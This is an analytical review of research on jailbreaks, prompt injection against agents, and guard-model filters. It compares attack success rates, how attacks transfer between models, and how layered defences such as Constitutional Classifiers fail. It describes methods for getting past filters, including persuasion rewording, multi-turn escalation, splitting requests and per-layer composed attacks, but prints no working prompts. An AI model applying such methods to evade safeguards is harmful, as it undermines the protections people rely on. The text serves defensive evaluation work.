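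The dollar amounts depend on the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24, while the estimate for finding the first one is $206. All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The ranking is more reliable, since Grok stayed the cheapest to jailbreak and Claude and GPT the most expensive under every setting the researchers tried.

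The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, because the random search found nothing that worked. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations work. But there are more than 100 million combinations, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would leave at least 10,000 that work. The same lower limit applies to biology on Grok and Gemini, where the random search also found nothing. It mostly reflects how extensively FAR.AI searched, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT is stronger.

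The tests also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, and such attacks have since had some success against the developers of both models that held. <br>

### How the judge and the filters affected the results

An answer counted as a success only if three automated checks found that it helped with the request, stayed on the subject, and contained enough of the harmful content listed for that request. People labelled 600 answers to test these checks. Together, the checks wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

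If the judge's errors were the same everywhere, the formula for measured success rates given earlier implies that a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, the threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes. If it had missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that always worked would have scored about 67% on average and failed to qualify. Ten combinations qualified on Grok 4.3, so the errors must have been uneven, but they may still have kept some biology jailbreaks from qualifying on the newer models.

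Filters are another likely reason for the lack of biology jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues sent plain biology requests with no jailbreak, all four companies' systems blocked at least 80% of them before the model generated anything. For plain cyber requests, the systems around Grok and Gemini blocked none at that stage, and both models had universal cyber jailbreaks. According to the announcement, $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain, but the technical report doesn't support this for biology.

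Defences other than early blocking also worked. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked fewer than 3% of plain chemical requests before generation, yet none of the 1,500 combinations was universal there either. The model's own refusals or a later filter must have kept them from being universal.

### Techniques that carry over

Timm and colleagues also examined how well individual techniques transfer between models and domains. They measured each technique's lift, which is the success rate of combinations that include it minus the success rate of those that don't. If combinations with a certain role-play succeed 30% of the time and the rest succeed 20%, the role-play's lift is 10 percentage points.

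Of six techniques tested on Grok and Gemini, three consistently raised the success rate across both models and the different domains, while the other three helped only in some cases. Some techniques therefore seem to exploit weaknesses the two models share, while others depend on the model or the subject.

The comparison covers only two models, both with many universal jailbreaks, so it can't show whether the same techniques had any effect on Claude or GPT. The expert also didn't combine the techniques at random. If the expert often paired a weak technique with a strong one, the weak one would look more effective than it was.

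Most of the techniques came from public sources, but the researchers usually rewrote them. They expected companies to have patched the exact wording of widely shared prompts, but thought the underlying mechanism would still work when reworded. In the terms used earlier, they expected technique transfer to outlast exact transfer.

This is plausible, and the results on Grok and Gemini show that rewritten public techniques still work. But the researchers didn't run the original prompts for comparison, so the tests don't show how much the rewriting helped. Companies can also train models against a mechanism, as the results for Claude and GPT suggest.

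### One prompt for every model

In April 2025, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues claimed much broader exact transfer in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*. They announced a technique that combines role-play with another method, and claimed that a single prompt could work on all the major frontier models. They work for HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, so this is a vendor's claim about a problem its products address.

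Five days later, the company's own *Universal Bypass Discovery* (Sestito, 2025) was more cautious, describing the technique as working on "nearly all" major models and listing versions of GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude, Llama, DeepSeek and others. A prompt that works on a model could be one that succeeds on most harmful requests or one that succeeded once. The listed models are also well over a year old, so the claim is weak evidence about whether any single prompt would work across today's leading systems.

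*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how many models one fixed prompt can work on. The researchers wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each one once to 25 models from nine providers, without adapting the poems to any model. (The Indian Express later reported 31 models, but the paper lists 25.)

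The poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a harmful answer to all 20 poems, and GPT-5 nano to none. The two most successful poems worked on 21 of the 25 models, and the least successful worked on six. "Universal" in the paper's title therefore fits the general technique of using verse better than it fits any one poem.

The researchers tested whether the effect depended on skilful writing by having DeepSeek-R1, one of the 25 models, turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse. The average success rate rose from 8.08% for the plain requests to 43.07% for the verse. The table compares the providers' rates, rounded to the nearest percent. The handmade column averages the paper's rates for each provider's models.

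| Provider | Handmade poems | Plain requests | Same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 92% | 10% | 72% |
| Google | 88% | 9% | 66% |
| Mistral AI | 87% | 22% | 71% |
| Qwen | 80% | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot AI | 75% | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 70% | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 40% | 12% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 30% | 2% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 2% | 9% |

The comparison between plain requests and verse is the study's strongest evidence because it tests the same requests in both forms and uses a large number of them. Verse weakened refusals on most models, though by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer harmful answers to the verse.

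The higher rates for handmade poems are harder to interpret. They covered different subjects, and the paper calls them the "Top 20", which suggests that the researchers may have picked them from a larger set. The judging may also have been generous. Three language models decided by majority vote whether an answer was unsafe, and the rules let them count an answer as unsafe if it merely went along with a harmful request. The researchers checked a sample against human labels and reported strong agreement, but didn't measure whether the answers would have helped an attacker.

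### Resisting one disguise but not another

Models that rarely complied with harmful requests written as poems did not always resist requests hidden in stories. In a follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests inside 40 short stories and tested them on the same 25 models plus Gemini 3 Pro. The average success rate was 71.3%. The paper's text presents this as the result for all 40 stories, but the heading of one table attributes it to the ten best.

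The stories worked on 47.5% of attempts against Anthropic's models, up from 30% for the handmade poems. The change was larger for OpenAI's models. Success rates against them had ranged from 0% to 65% with the poems, and were 10% or below for the three GPT-5 models, but ranged from 35% to 57% with the stories. A model that resists harmful requests written as poems may therefore still fail to recognise them in other literary forms.

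Model size also had different effects in the two studies. Smaller GPT-5 models resisted verse better than larger ones, perhaps because they had more trouble understanding the request in the poem. This would be the same kind of failure that makes some ciphers useless against less capable models. But the smaller of OpenAI's two open models was more vulnerable to verse than the larger one, and size made no clear difference to whether the stories worked.

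### When an attack makes a model safer

Some jailbreaks make a model less likely to give a harmful answer. Maple and colleagues found this in a jailbreak benchmark published in October 2026 by MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI tests. They tested eight models with downloadable weights on 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, with and without known jailbreaks, and reported results for 11 attacks.

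Across all eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attack to 18.65% under attack. The average rise for the three smaller models was about 21 percentage points, so the overall figures imply that the average change for the five larger models was roughly zero. Three of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

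A model might appear safer because it recognises the jailbreak and refuses everything that looks like one, because it misunderstands the disguised request and answers something harmless, or because the judge fails to notice a harmful answer written in code. Maple and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was correct. A model that recognises a jailbreak has a working defence, but one that misunderstands it may become vulnerable as it grows more capable.

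The average also combines strong and weak attacks. Role-plays and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules and small changes to the text did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, close to the rate for plain requests. Angell and colleagues also found that role-plays transferred better than ciphers. A real attacker would choose the strongest attack, so a small average increase could falsely reassure a developer.

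The attacks often had the most effect on requests that models normally refused. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about indiscriminate weapons rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. The starting rates reflect only a few unsafe answers. Eight models each received 24 requests per category, so 1.56% is three answers out of 192. For sexual content, where models already gave unsafe answers 20.31% of the time, the rate fell slightly under attack.

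Errors by the judge make all these rates uncertain. On a set of answers labelled by people, the judge flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's answers even if all of them had been safe. The reported rates were far lower, so the judge's error rate must vary a great deal with the kind of answer. This means that readers can't use the published error rates to correct the results, and that some of the difference between plain and disguised requests may come from the judge.

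### Attacks on agents

Public competitions test a wider range of attacks because hundreds of people can try their own ideas. Several have targeted agents, AI systems that can use tools such as email or a web browser. Attackers often use indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document or message that the agent will read while doing a task for its user.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants attacked agents based on 22 models, using direct instructions or indirect injection, without knowing which model they faced. Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust.

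A later competition focused on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are much lower than those for poems, but they count individual attempts, including the many that fail while people work out an attack. If participants had divided their attempts equally among the models, a 0.5% success rate would still mean about 100 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. The rates also don't measure transfer, because participants could learn from one attempt and improve the next.

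The better evidence of transfer is that some attack strategies worked on 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours in the competition and on several model families. The paper suggests that this reveals a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, which is reasonable because an agent has to read outside text to do its job and may mistake part of it for a command. However, the technique may have transferred rather than the exact attack.

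The organisers also released 95 attacks that had succeeded on a Qwen model but did not transfer to any closed model. These attacks show that success on an open model doesn't guarantee success on a closed one. They don't show how often attacks transfer, because the organisers chose them for having failed to transfer.

Repeated competitions could show whether attack strategies still work after companies change their models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the indirect-injection competition in 2026, the latest in August. Researchers could usefully rerun each round's successful attacks, unchanged, on the models in the next round.

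### Why an attack may succeed on many models

Models with weak safeguards will have many successful attacks in common even if their weaknesses are unrelated, so an attack that works on several models doesn't by itself show that they share a weakness.

FAR.AI's results show the difficulty. Of the 500 expert combinations, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 385 + 231 is 116 more than 500, at least 116 combinations must have been universal on both, though perhaps in different domains. That is a lot of exact transfer. But if success on one model had no connection with success on the other, the expected overlap would be even larger:

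500 × (385 / 500) × (231 / 500) ≈ 178.

The published totals allow for an overlap anywhere from 116 to 231. An overlap near 178 would be no evidence of a shared weakness, while one near 231 would mean that almost everything that broke Gemini also broke Grok.

Even an overlap well above 178 might only mean, as with Angell and colleagues' scores, that some attacks are stronger than others on every model. A stronger test would compare combinations of similar overall strength and check whether the two models still tend to fail on the same ones. Researchers would need the result of every attack on every model to do this, but MLCommons withholds those detailed results, partly to avoid helping attackers.

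The choice of attacks can also make models appear to share a weakness. FAR.AI's expert preferred techniques with a good track record. Maple and colleagues tried several versions of each attack on three models and kept the versions that worked best. One of those three, a small Qwen model, was also among the eight models in the final test. Attacks chosen this way should succeed more often than typical ones, especially on models similar to those used in the selection.

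Selection can also have the opposite effect. Companies can train against public jailbreaks, so a model may do well on familiar techniques and badly on a new one. The results for poems and stories make this a real concern. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is good evidence that those attacks don't work, but much weaker evidence about untried ones.

It is hard to tell from these comparisons which safeguard failed. MLCommons tested models with downloadable weights, where the main defence is usually refusal training. FAR.AI tested commercial services, which may also have filters, so a successful jailbreak may have got past a filter or met none that covered the subject. The Indian Express article quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that Claude has many layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". To check a claim like that, researchers have to record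 how each layer responds to the same attack.

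## Laboratory tests of input and output filters

Outsiders can rarely check whether an attack that bypasses one layer of a commercial system also bypasses the next, because they can't run its filters separately. In a laboratory, researchers can put filters of their choice around an open model and run the same attacks with and without them. Most of these filters are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label text as harmful or harmless.

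### Six filters around one model

McKenzie and colleagues built such a pipeline around Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They tested six filters, using each in turn as both the input and output filter. Four were the ready-made guard models Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The other two were ordinary chat models, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, prompted to answer whether a text was dangerous. For these two, the filter's score was the probability that the chat model assigned to "yes" rather than "no".

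To compare the filters fairly, the researchers set the thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, with the refusals split as evenly as possible between the input and output filters. That rate is too high for most products, so the test favoured the defence.

The tests used three published attacks, none of which adapts to filters. PAP rewords a request using persuasion techniques, ReNeLLM rewrites it and places it inside another task, and Best-of-N makes random changes to the text. The requests came from StrongREJECT's set of 313 and from ClearHarm, whose requests are impossible to fulfil without giving dangerous information. Each attack had several tries at each request (40 for PAP) and counted as successful if any try worked. The table gives the success rates of the two stronger attacks.

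| Filter | PAP, StrongREJECT | ReNeLLM, StrongREJECT | PAP, ClearHarm | ReNeLLM, ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 0% | 84% | 28% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 1% | 77% | 42% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 4% | 64% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 2% | 13% | 1% |
| Prompted Qwen3 | 33% | 20% | 1% | 9% |
| Prompted Gemma 2 | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PAP got past all four ready-made guards on a substantial share of requests. With Llama Guard 4 in place, PAP's success rate on ClearHarm fell only from 99% to 84%. WildGuard stopped nearly all the ReNeLLM attacks on StrongREJECT but none on ClearHarm, so a filter's result on one set of requests may not predict its result on another well. Best-of-N was much weaker, and its success rate never exceeded 4% with any filter.

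Some of the guards may perform better than these figures suggest. Their developers designed them to read the request along with the answer, but McKenzie and colleagues left the request blank when they used them as output filters.

The prompted Gemma 2 filter did best, even though Google had fine-tuned ShieldGemma from the same base model to detect harmful text. The prompt may explain part of this. McKenzie and colleagues instructed the filter to ignore any purpose the user gives, and one of their examples was a dangerous question presented as an academic exercise, which is the kind of framing PAP often uses.

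PAP still succeeded on 12% of the StrongREJECT requests against this filter. The researchers suggest that many of those requests have both legitimate and harmful uses, so the request and the answer can more easily look innocent.

The success rates in the table also depend on the number of tries, so a high rate doesn't mean that most individual tries passed. If a pair of filters stopped 90% of the rewordings that work on the model, at least one of 40 independent tries would still get through 98.5% of the time. Real tries aren't independent, because a filter that recognises a topic will probably catch most rewordings of it.

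In one example from the study's appendix, an attack defeated the model but left the filters almost unaffected. Qwen3-14B refused the plain version of the request, which the Gemma 2 input filter scored at 1.0000. After PAP reworded the request, the model answered it, but the input filter's score fell only to 0.9998, far above the blocking threshold of about 0.047. The output filter scored the answer at 0.9964, also far above its threshold of about 0.011. The filters only have to classify text, so they lack the conflict between helping and refusing that persuasion can exploit in a chat model.

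### Composition and transfer in one attack

An attack that targeted each layer separately then succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests against the Gemma 2 pipeline. The success rate was 33% when the researchers prepared the parts of the attack that defeat the filters only on a proxy pipeline with different filters.

The 71% figure comes from an attack that combined separate parts, one for each filter. The attacker developed these parts by querying the target pipeline and seeing which layer had blocked each attempt. The result is therefore not evidence that the layers share a weakness.

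The 33% figure includes transfer because the parts of the attack that defeated the Gemma 2 filters were prepared on a pipeline with Qwen3 filters and simpler prompts. PAP, the part that defeated the model, needed no preparation on a proxy. However, McKenzie and colleagues saved time by testing the prepared parts on the target's individual filters and choosing the best, which probably raised the figure.

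The 71% figure was also the highest success rate among four finished attacks. When the researchers repeated the feedback-based attack on StrongREJECT and with three other models in place of Qwen3-14B, its success rate stayed above 30%.

One form of the attack on the output filter didn't transfer, and an attacker would need that form against filters that score an answer while the model is still producing it. The transfer result may therefore not extend to such filters, which include the output filter in Constitutional Classifiers.

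The parts of the attack also interfered with one another. On the unprotected model, the composed attack succeeded less often than PAP alone because the added material sometimes made the model's answer less helpful or less relevant. The filters therefore still gave some protection even after the attacker had found ways past them.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike and running every request through all the layers, so that an attacker can't tell which layer refused a request, even from the response time. This would remove the feedback that the 71% attack relies on. It wouldn't stop the transferred attack, so they also recommend using filters that differ from any an attacker could obtain.

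### How often known jailbreaks pass guard models

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of attacks on guards protecting Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The table shows how often six kinds of attack passed three guards that read only the user's side of the conversation. GuardReasoner is a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Attack | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
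|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from the internet | 56% | 3% | 1% |
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 39% | 2% | 0% |
| Requests split into parts (DrAttack) | 84% | 50% | 36% |
| Requests in Bengali | 95% | 80% | 35% |
| Attacks over several messages (ActorAttack) | 97% | 76% | 74% |
| Adaptive attacks over several messages (X-Teaming) | 100% | 98% | 96% |

The newer guards detected almost all the familiar jailbreaks but missed most attacks spread over a conversation. Such an attack can begin with harmless questions and move gradually towards the harmful subject, so no single message has to look dangerous. A guard that does well on a public collection of jailbreak prompts may therefore offer little protection against these gradual attacks.

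An attack that passes the guard must also get the model to give a harmful answer. The Bengali requests passed Llama Guard 95% of the time, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a fully harmful answer to only 4.4% of them even without a guard.

Widely used filters also missed many known jailbreaks in more recent tests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 detected 54% of jailbreaks that people had used online, while OpenAI's moderation filter detected 49%. The paper proposes its own guard, which detected 87.5%, so its authors had an interest in showing that existing guards were weak. But Wang and colleagues similarly found that an older version of Llama Guard detected only 44% of the jailbreaks from the internet.

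*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It tested six filters against ten attacks and found that nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a filter, did especially well.

To measure false alarms, Xin and colleagues paired each of 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request for a history of bomb technology. Prompt Guard flagged every harmless request, so its high detection rate is worthless. The other filters were more selective:

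| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

These harmless requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the false-alarm rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. In *GuardrailAgent*, Prompt Guard flagged only 0.6% of harmless prompts, and in Wang and colleagues' tests it missed 60% of attacks. Researchers must have used different versions of Prompt Guard or different rules for turning its labels into a verdict, so a filter's name is of little use without those details.

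Known jailbreaks may also be easier for guards to catch because developers have trained the guards on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of the new ones. These figures imply that only about a tenth of the prompts were new, so the overall score mostly reflects the public ones.

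Young attributes the drop at least partly to public test prompts appearing in the guards' training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, which would lower the score even for a guard not trained on the public ones. Either way, the score on public prompts was a poor predictor of how the guard handled unfamiliar attacks.

Young also found a jailbreak that made two of the guards write harmful content themselves instead of blocking it. A guard built from a language model can still follow instructions in the text it is supposed to classify, so it may share this weakness with the model it protects.

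### When an attack beats both the model and the guard

If a guard catches only attacks that the model would have refused anyway, the system is no safer. The useful figure is the conditional pass rate, here the share of attacks passing the guard among those that beat the model. It can be estimated from the results of Wang and colleagues:

conditional pass rate ≈ success rate with the guard / success rate without it.

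Averaged over nine sets of attacks, the success rate was 23.7% without a guard and 22.7% with Llama Guard reading the user's messages. Llama Guard thus let through about 96% of the attacks that worked on the unguarded model, compared with 70% of all attacks. If its mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, the success rate would have fallen to about 17% (0.70 × 23.7%).

These averages depend heavily on X-Teaming, which beat the model 91% of the time and nearly always passed the guards. Leaving it out gives a different picture for each guard:

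| Guard | Share of all attacks that passed | Estimated share passing among attacks that beat the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 67% | 93% |
| WildGuard | 27% | 27% |
| GuardReasoner | 19% | 24% |

Llama Guard mostly caught attacks that the model resisted anyway. On average, WildGuard's errors did not overlap with the model's in this way, and GuardReasoner's did only a little. Llama Guard and the protected model both come from Meta's Llama family, which might explain some of their overlap. Another possible explanation is that a weak guard catches only crude attacks that any reasonably well-trained model would refuse.

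The estimates are rough because the researchers ran the model separately with and without each guard, and the averages combine very different attacks. Some sets had only 100 prompts, so a few answers could change the result.

Attacks that beat the model can also be easier for a guard to catch. In the ActorAttack conversations, WildGuard let through 76% of all attacks but only about 66% of those that beat the model. For GuardReasoner, the figures were 74% and 63%. An attack has to convey enough of the harmful request for the model to answer it, which can also help the guard recognise it.

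### When both filters miss the same attack

The experiments by Xin and colleagues allow a similar check on input and output filters. They placed the same filter before each model, where it read only the prompt, and after the model, where it read only the answer. The results for Mistral-7B are the most useful because this open model seldom resisted the attacks. A model that often refuses produces many harmless refusals, which an output filter rightly passes.

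AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP automatically search for prompts that jailbreak a model, and each succeeded against Mistral-7B at least 94% of the time. The table compares the share of attacks that passed both filters with the share expected if the two filters' errors were unrelated.

| Filter | Attack | Passed input filter | Passed output filter | Expected to pass both | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
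| OpenAI moderation | AutoDAN | 51% | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| OpenAI moderation | PAIR | 27% | 22% | 6% | 18% |
| OpenAI moderation | TAP | 29% | 66% | 19% | 28% |
| Llama Guard | AutoDAN | 33% | 19% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama Guard | PAIR | 13% | 24% | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard | TAP | 13% | 31% | 4% | 8% |

In every row, more attacks passed both filters than expected. With Llama Guard and PAIR, 24% of all answers passed the output filter, compared with about 69% of answers to attacks that had passed the input filter.

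A filter may also miss both the request and the answer because it does not recognise the topic as harmful, in which case no jailbreak is needed. When Xin and colleagues sent harmful requests without disguise, the OpenAI filter missed 23% of them, so unrecognised topics could account for much of the overlap between the requests and answers it missed. Llama Guard missed only 4%, so disguise probably played a larger part in its results.

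Using the same filter twice also makes shared errors likely, so the table is weak evidence about two filters built in different ways. Some figures elsewhere in the study are impossible. For one attack on GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard blocked 92% of prompts at the input, yet 21% are reported to have passed both stages. The rows above don't have this problem, but small differences between them aren't reliable.

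### What an exchange filter gains and risks

An exchange filter reads the attacker's words, so it can repeat the input filter's mistakes, especially when the two filters share an underlying model or training data. Those words can also help it interpret the answer.

Context can help or hurt a filter. Suppose an exchange filter adds a score for the request to a score for the answer and blocks any total of 0.5 or more. If a suspicious request scores 0.45 and a coded answer scores 0.10, the exchange filter blocks the total of 0.55, although separate filters with the same threshold would pass both texts. But if an attacker writes a request so reassuring that it scores −0.20, a harmful answer that scores 0.60 passes with a total of 0.40, although an answer-only filter would block it. Real filters don't simply add scores, but context can also shift their decisions in either direction.

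Wang and colleagues compared guards that read only the request with the same guards applied after the model had answered. The attacks' average success rate across all nine sets differed little between the two setups. It was 22.7% when Llama Guard read only the request and 22.5% when it was applied after the answer. The corresponding rates were 14.3% and 15.8% with WildGuard, and 13.5% and 14.1% with GuardReasoner.

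The averages combine opposite effects on different attacks. Running GuardReasoner after the answer instead of before it lowered the attack success rate from 8% to 3% for requests split into parts, and from 14.3% to 10.7% for ActorAttack conversations. In both cases, the request may look innocent until the answer reveals its purpose. But for the 1,000 jailbreaks collected from the internet, the success rate rose from zero to 2.3%. Those prompts are often easy to recognise as jailbreaks, and a guard that judges the answer may pass an exchange it would have blocked on the request alone.

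A developer may therefore have good reason to use both an input filter and an exchange filter, since the second is not simply a better version of the first. These results don't show how often the exchange filter would repeat the input filter's mistakes. To measure that, researchers could collect attacks that had passed an input filter, then run an exchange filter on each attack and the model's answer, and run an answer-only filter built from the same model as the exchange filter on the answer alone. If the exchange filter let more of the attacks through, seeing the request would be doing more harm than good. McKenzie and colleagues left exchange filters out of their own pipeline but expect real pipelines to include them for ambiguous cases.

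### Using transfer as a warning

Waiting for a large model's answer can be slow and expensive, especially if a filter then blocks it. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, avoid the wait by using transfer as a defence. If a jailbreak made for a large model often works on a small one too, the small model's unsafe answer can warn that the large model is under attack. The safeguard works as follows:

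1. A small "draft" model, with 125 or 135 million parameters, writes 20 answers to the user's request.
2. Llama Guard 2 reads each answer beside the request and labels it safe or unsafe. Refusals by the draft model also count as a warning.
3. If more than 15% of the drafts give a warning, which means at least four of the 20, the system blocks the request.
4. Otherwise, the large model answers, with no further filter.

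The user never receives the drafts, so their quality doesn't matter. The researchers tested the safeguard on jailbreaks made for three larger models: Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B and Phi-3-medium.

The tests measured the defence failure rate, the share of jailbreak prompts that the guard labelled safe. Adding the 125-million-parameter draft model lowered this rate by 32.4% on average, compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the request. Nearly all the gain came from optimised suffixes made with GCG, for which the rate fell by an average of 57%, compared with 7.7% for AutoDAN.

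This difference fits the idea behind the safeguard, which helps most against attacks that transfer well. GCG prompts transferred from the large models to the small ones at rates of up to 88%, while AutoDAN's highest rate was 53% and most of its rates were below 20%.

Cai and colleagues also report an average failure rate 17.4% lower than when the same guard read the large model's actual answer. The results varied widely between attacks and models, with a standard deviation of 44.7%, so the average is a poor guide to any one case. The measure may also overstate the failure rate of the guard that reads the real answer. If the large model refuses a jailbreak and the guard correctly labels the refusal safe, the formula counts this as a failed defence.

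The gain in speed is clearer. The safeguard took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, while waiting for the large model's answer took more than 334 seconds in the slowest case. The safeguard passed 98% of harmless prompts, about the same as Llama Guard 2 without the drafts. But those prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects would be a harder test.

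The researchers argue that the system can detect a jailbreak that only sometimes works on the draft model, since even a few unsafe drafts distinguish it from a harmless request. But the system blocks a request only if at least four of the 20 drafts are unsafe. If the drafts were independent and each had a 50% chance of being unsafe, it would block the request 99.9% of the time. If the chance were 10%, it would block the request only 13% of the time.

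Blocking after a single unsafe draft would raise that 13% to 88%, but it would also make false alarms much more common. If the guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless drafts, the system would block about 18% of harmless requests.

It is also uncertain how much of the warning comes from transfer. A tiny model may have so little refusal training that it answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Unsafe drafts would then show only that the request was harmful. The researchers compared jailbreak prompts with harmless ones, and that comparison can't separate the two explanations. Sending the draft model the same harmful requests without the jailbreaks would help to separate them.

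An attacker who knows about the safeguard needs a jailbreak that works on the large model but fails on the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the two models have different token lists. Their argument isn't very reassuring, because many jailbreaks fail to transfer even when the attacker doesn't try to prevent it. A cipher that only the large model can decode might be enough. Keeping an output filter on the large model's answer would give the system a second chance to catch such an attack, and the draft model would still save time on the attacks it recognised.

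## Red-team tests of deployed systems

Commercial systems face attackers who can study a refusal and try again. These systems also have safeguards that laboratory pipelines usually lack, such as account bans and monitoring across many conversations. The most detailed public results come from Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it places around some Claude models.

### Thousands of hours against one system

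*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bug-bounty programme in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system. Participants had to get answers to ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

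No report contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. At a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report contained more than six answers. The attackers extracted some harmful information, but they found no method that worked on all ten questions.

One report at first seemed to describe a universal jailbreak. The output filter had correctly flagged the answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the attacker afterwards. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed this fault.

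That early version also refused far too many harmless requests. The researchers then built a more practical one, trained to block information about chemical weapons, and ran automated tests using jailbreaks held out of its training data. The model refused 14% of the jailbreaks without the filters and over 95% with them. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports the same result as an attack success rate, which fell from 86% to 4.4% across 10,000 prompts.

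By these figures, about 5% of the attacks that worked on the model alone also got past the filters (4.4 / 86). The best guard in Wang and colleagues' tests let through an estimated 24%, though of a different set of attacks. But the prompts in Anthropic's test weren't adapted to the filters, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. The filters increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

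The two main results therefore describe different versions of the system. Paid attackers failed to break a version that was too strict to release, while the 95% figure comes from automated tests of a more usable one.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gives a later figure of one fully successful attack in over 3,700 hours of human attempts against Constitutional Classifiers. This probably refers to the public demonstration that Anthropic ran in early 2025, since the bounty programme had found no such attack. One success in that time is a good record, but an attacker who gets a working jailbreak from someone else doesn't have to repeat the search.

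### Replacing two filters with one

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the original design. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces that the input filter let through, and others had the model disguise its answer so that the output filter missed it. In response, Anthropic replaced the separate filters with an exchange filter.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the designs by how often testers found a high-risk vulnerability. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight harmful questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

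| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two exchange filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the original design got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding them. Only one attack on the single exchange filter did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

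The improvement is less certain than it looks from the rates, because the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally easy to break, chance alone would still produce a split of 13 to 2, or one even more favourable to the exchange filter, about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers thought this mattered little.

The new exchange filter was a larger model than the original output filter and cost about 50% more to run, so some of the gain may have come from using a more capable model rather than from reading each answer alongside its request. Even so, one filter did at least as well as two, so the number of layers in a system is a poor guide to its strength.

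The third system uses two exchange filters mainly to save money. A small filter screens every exchange, and a larger one examines only those that the small filter flags, about 10% of traffic. The system blocks an exchange only if both filters flag it.

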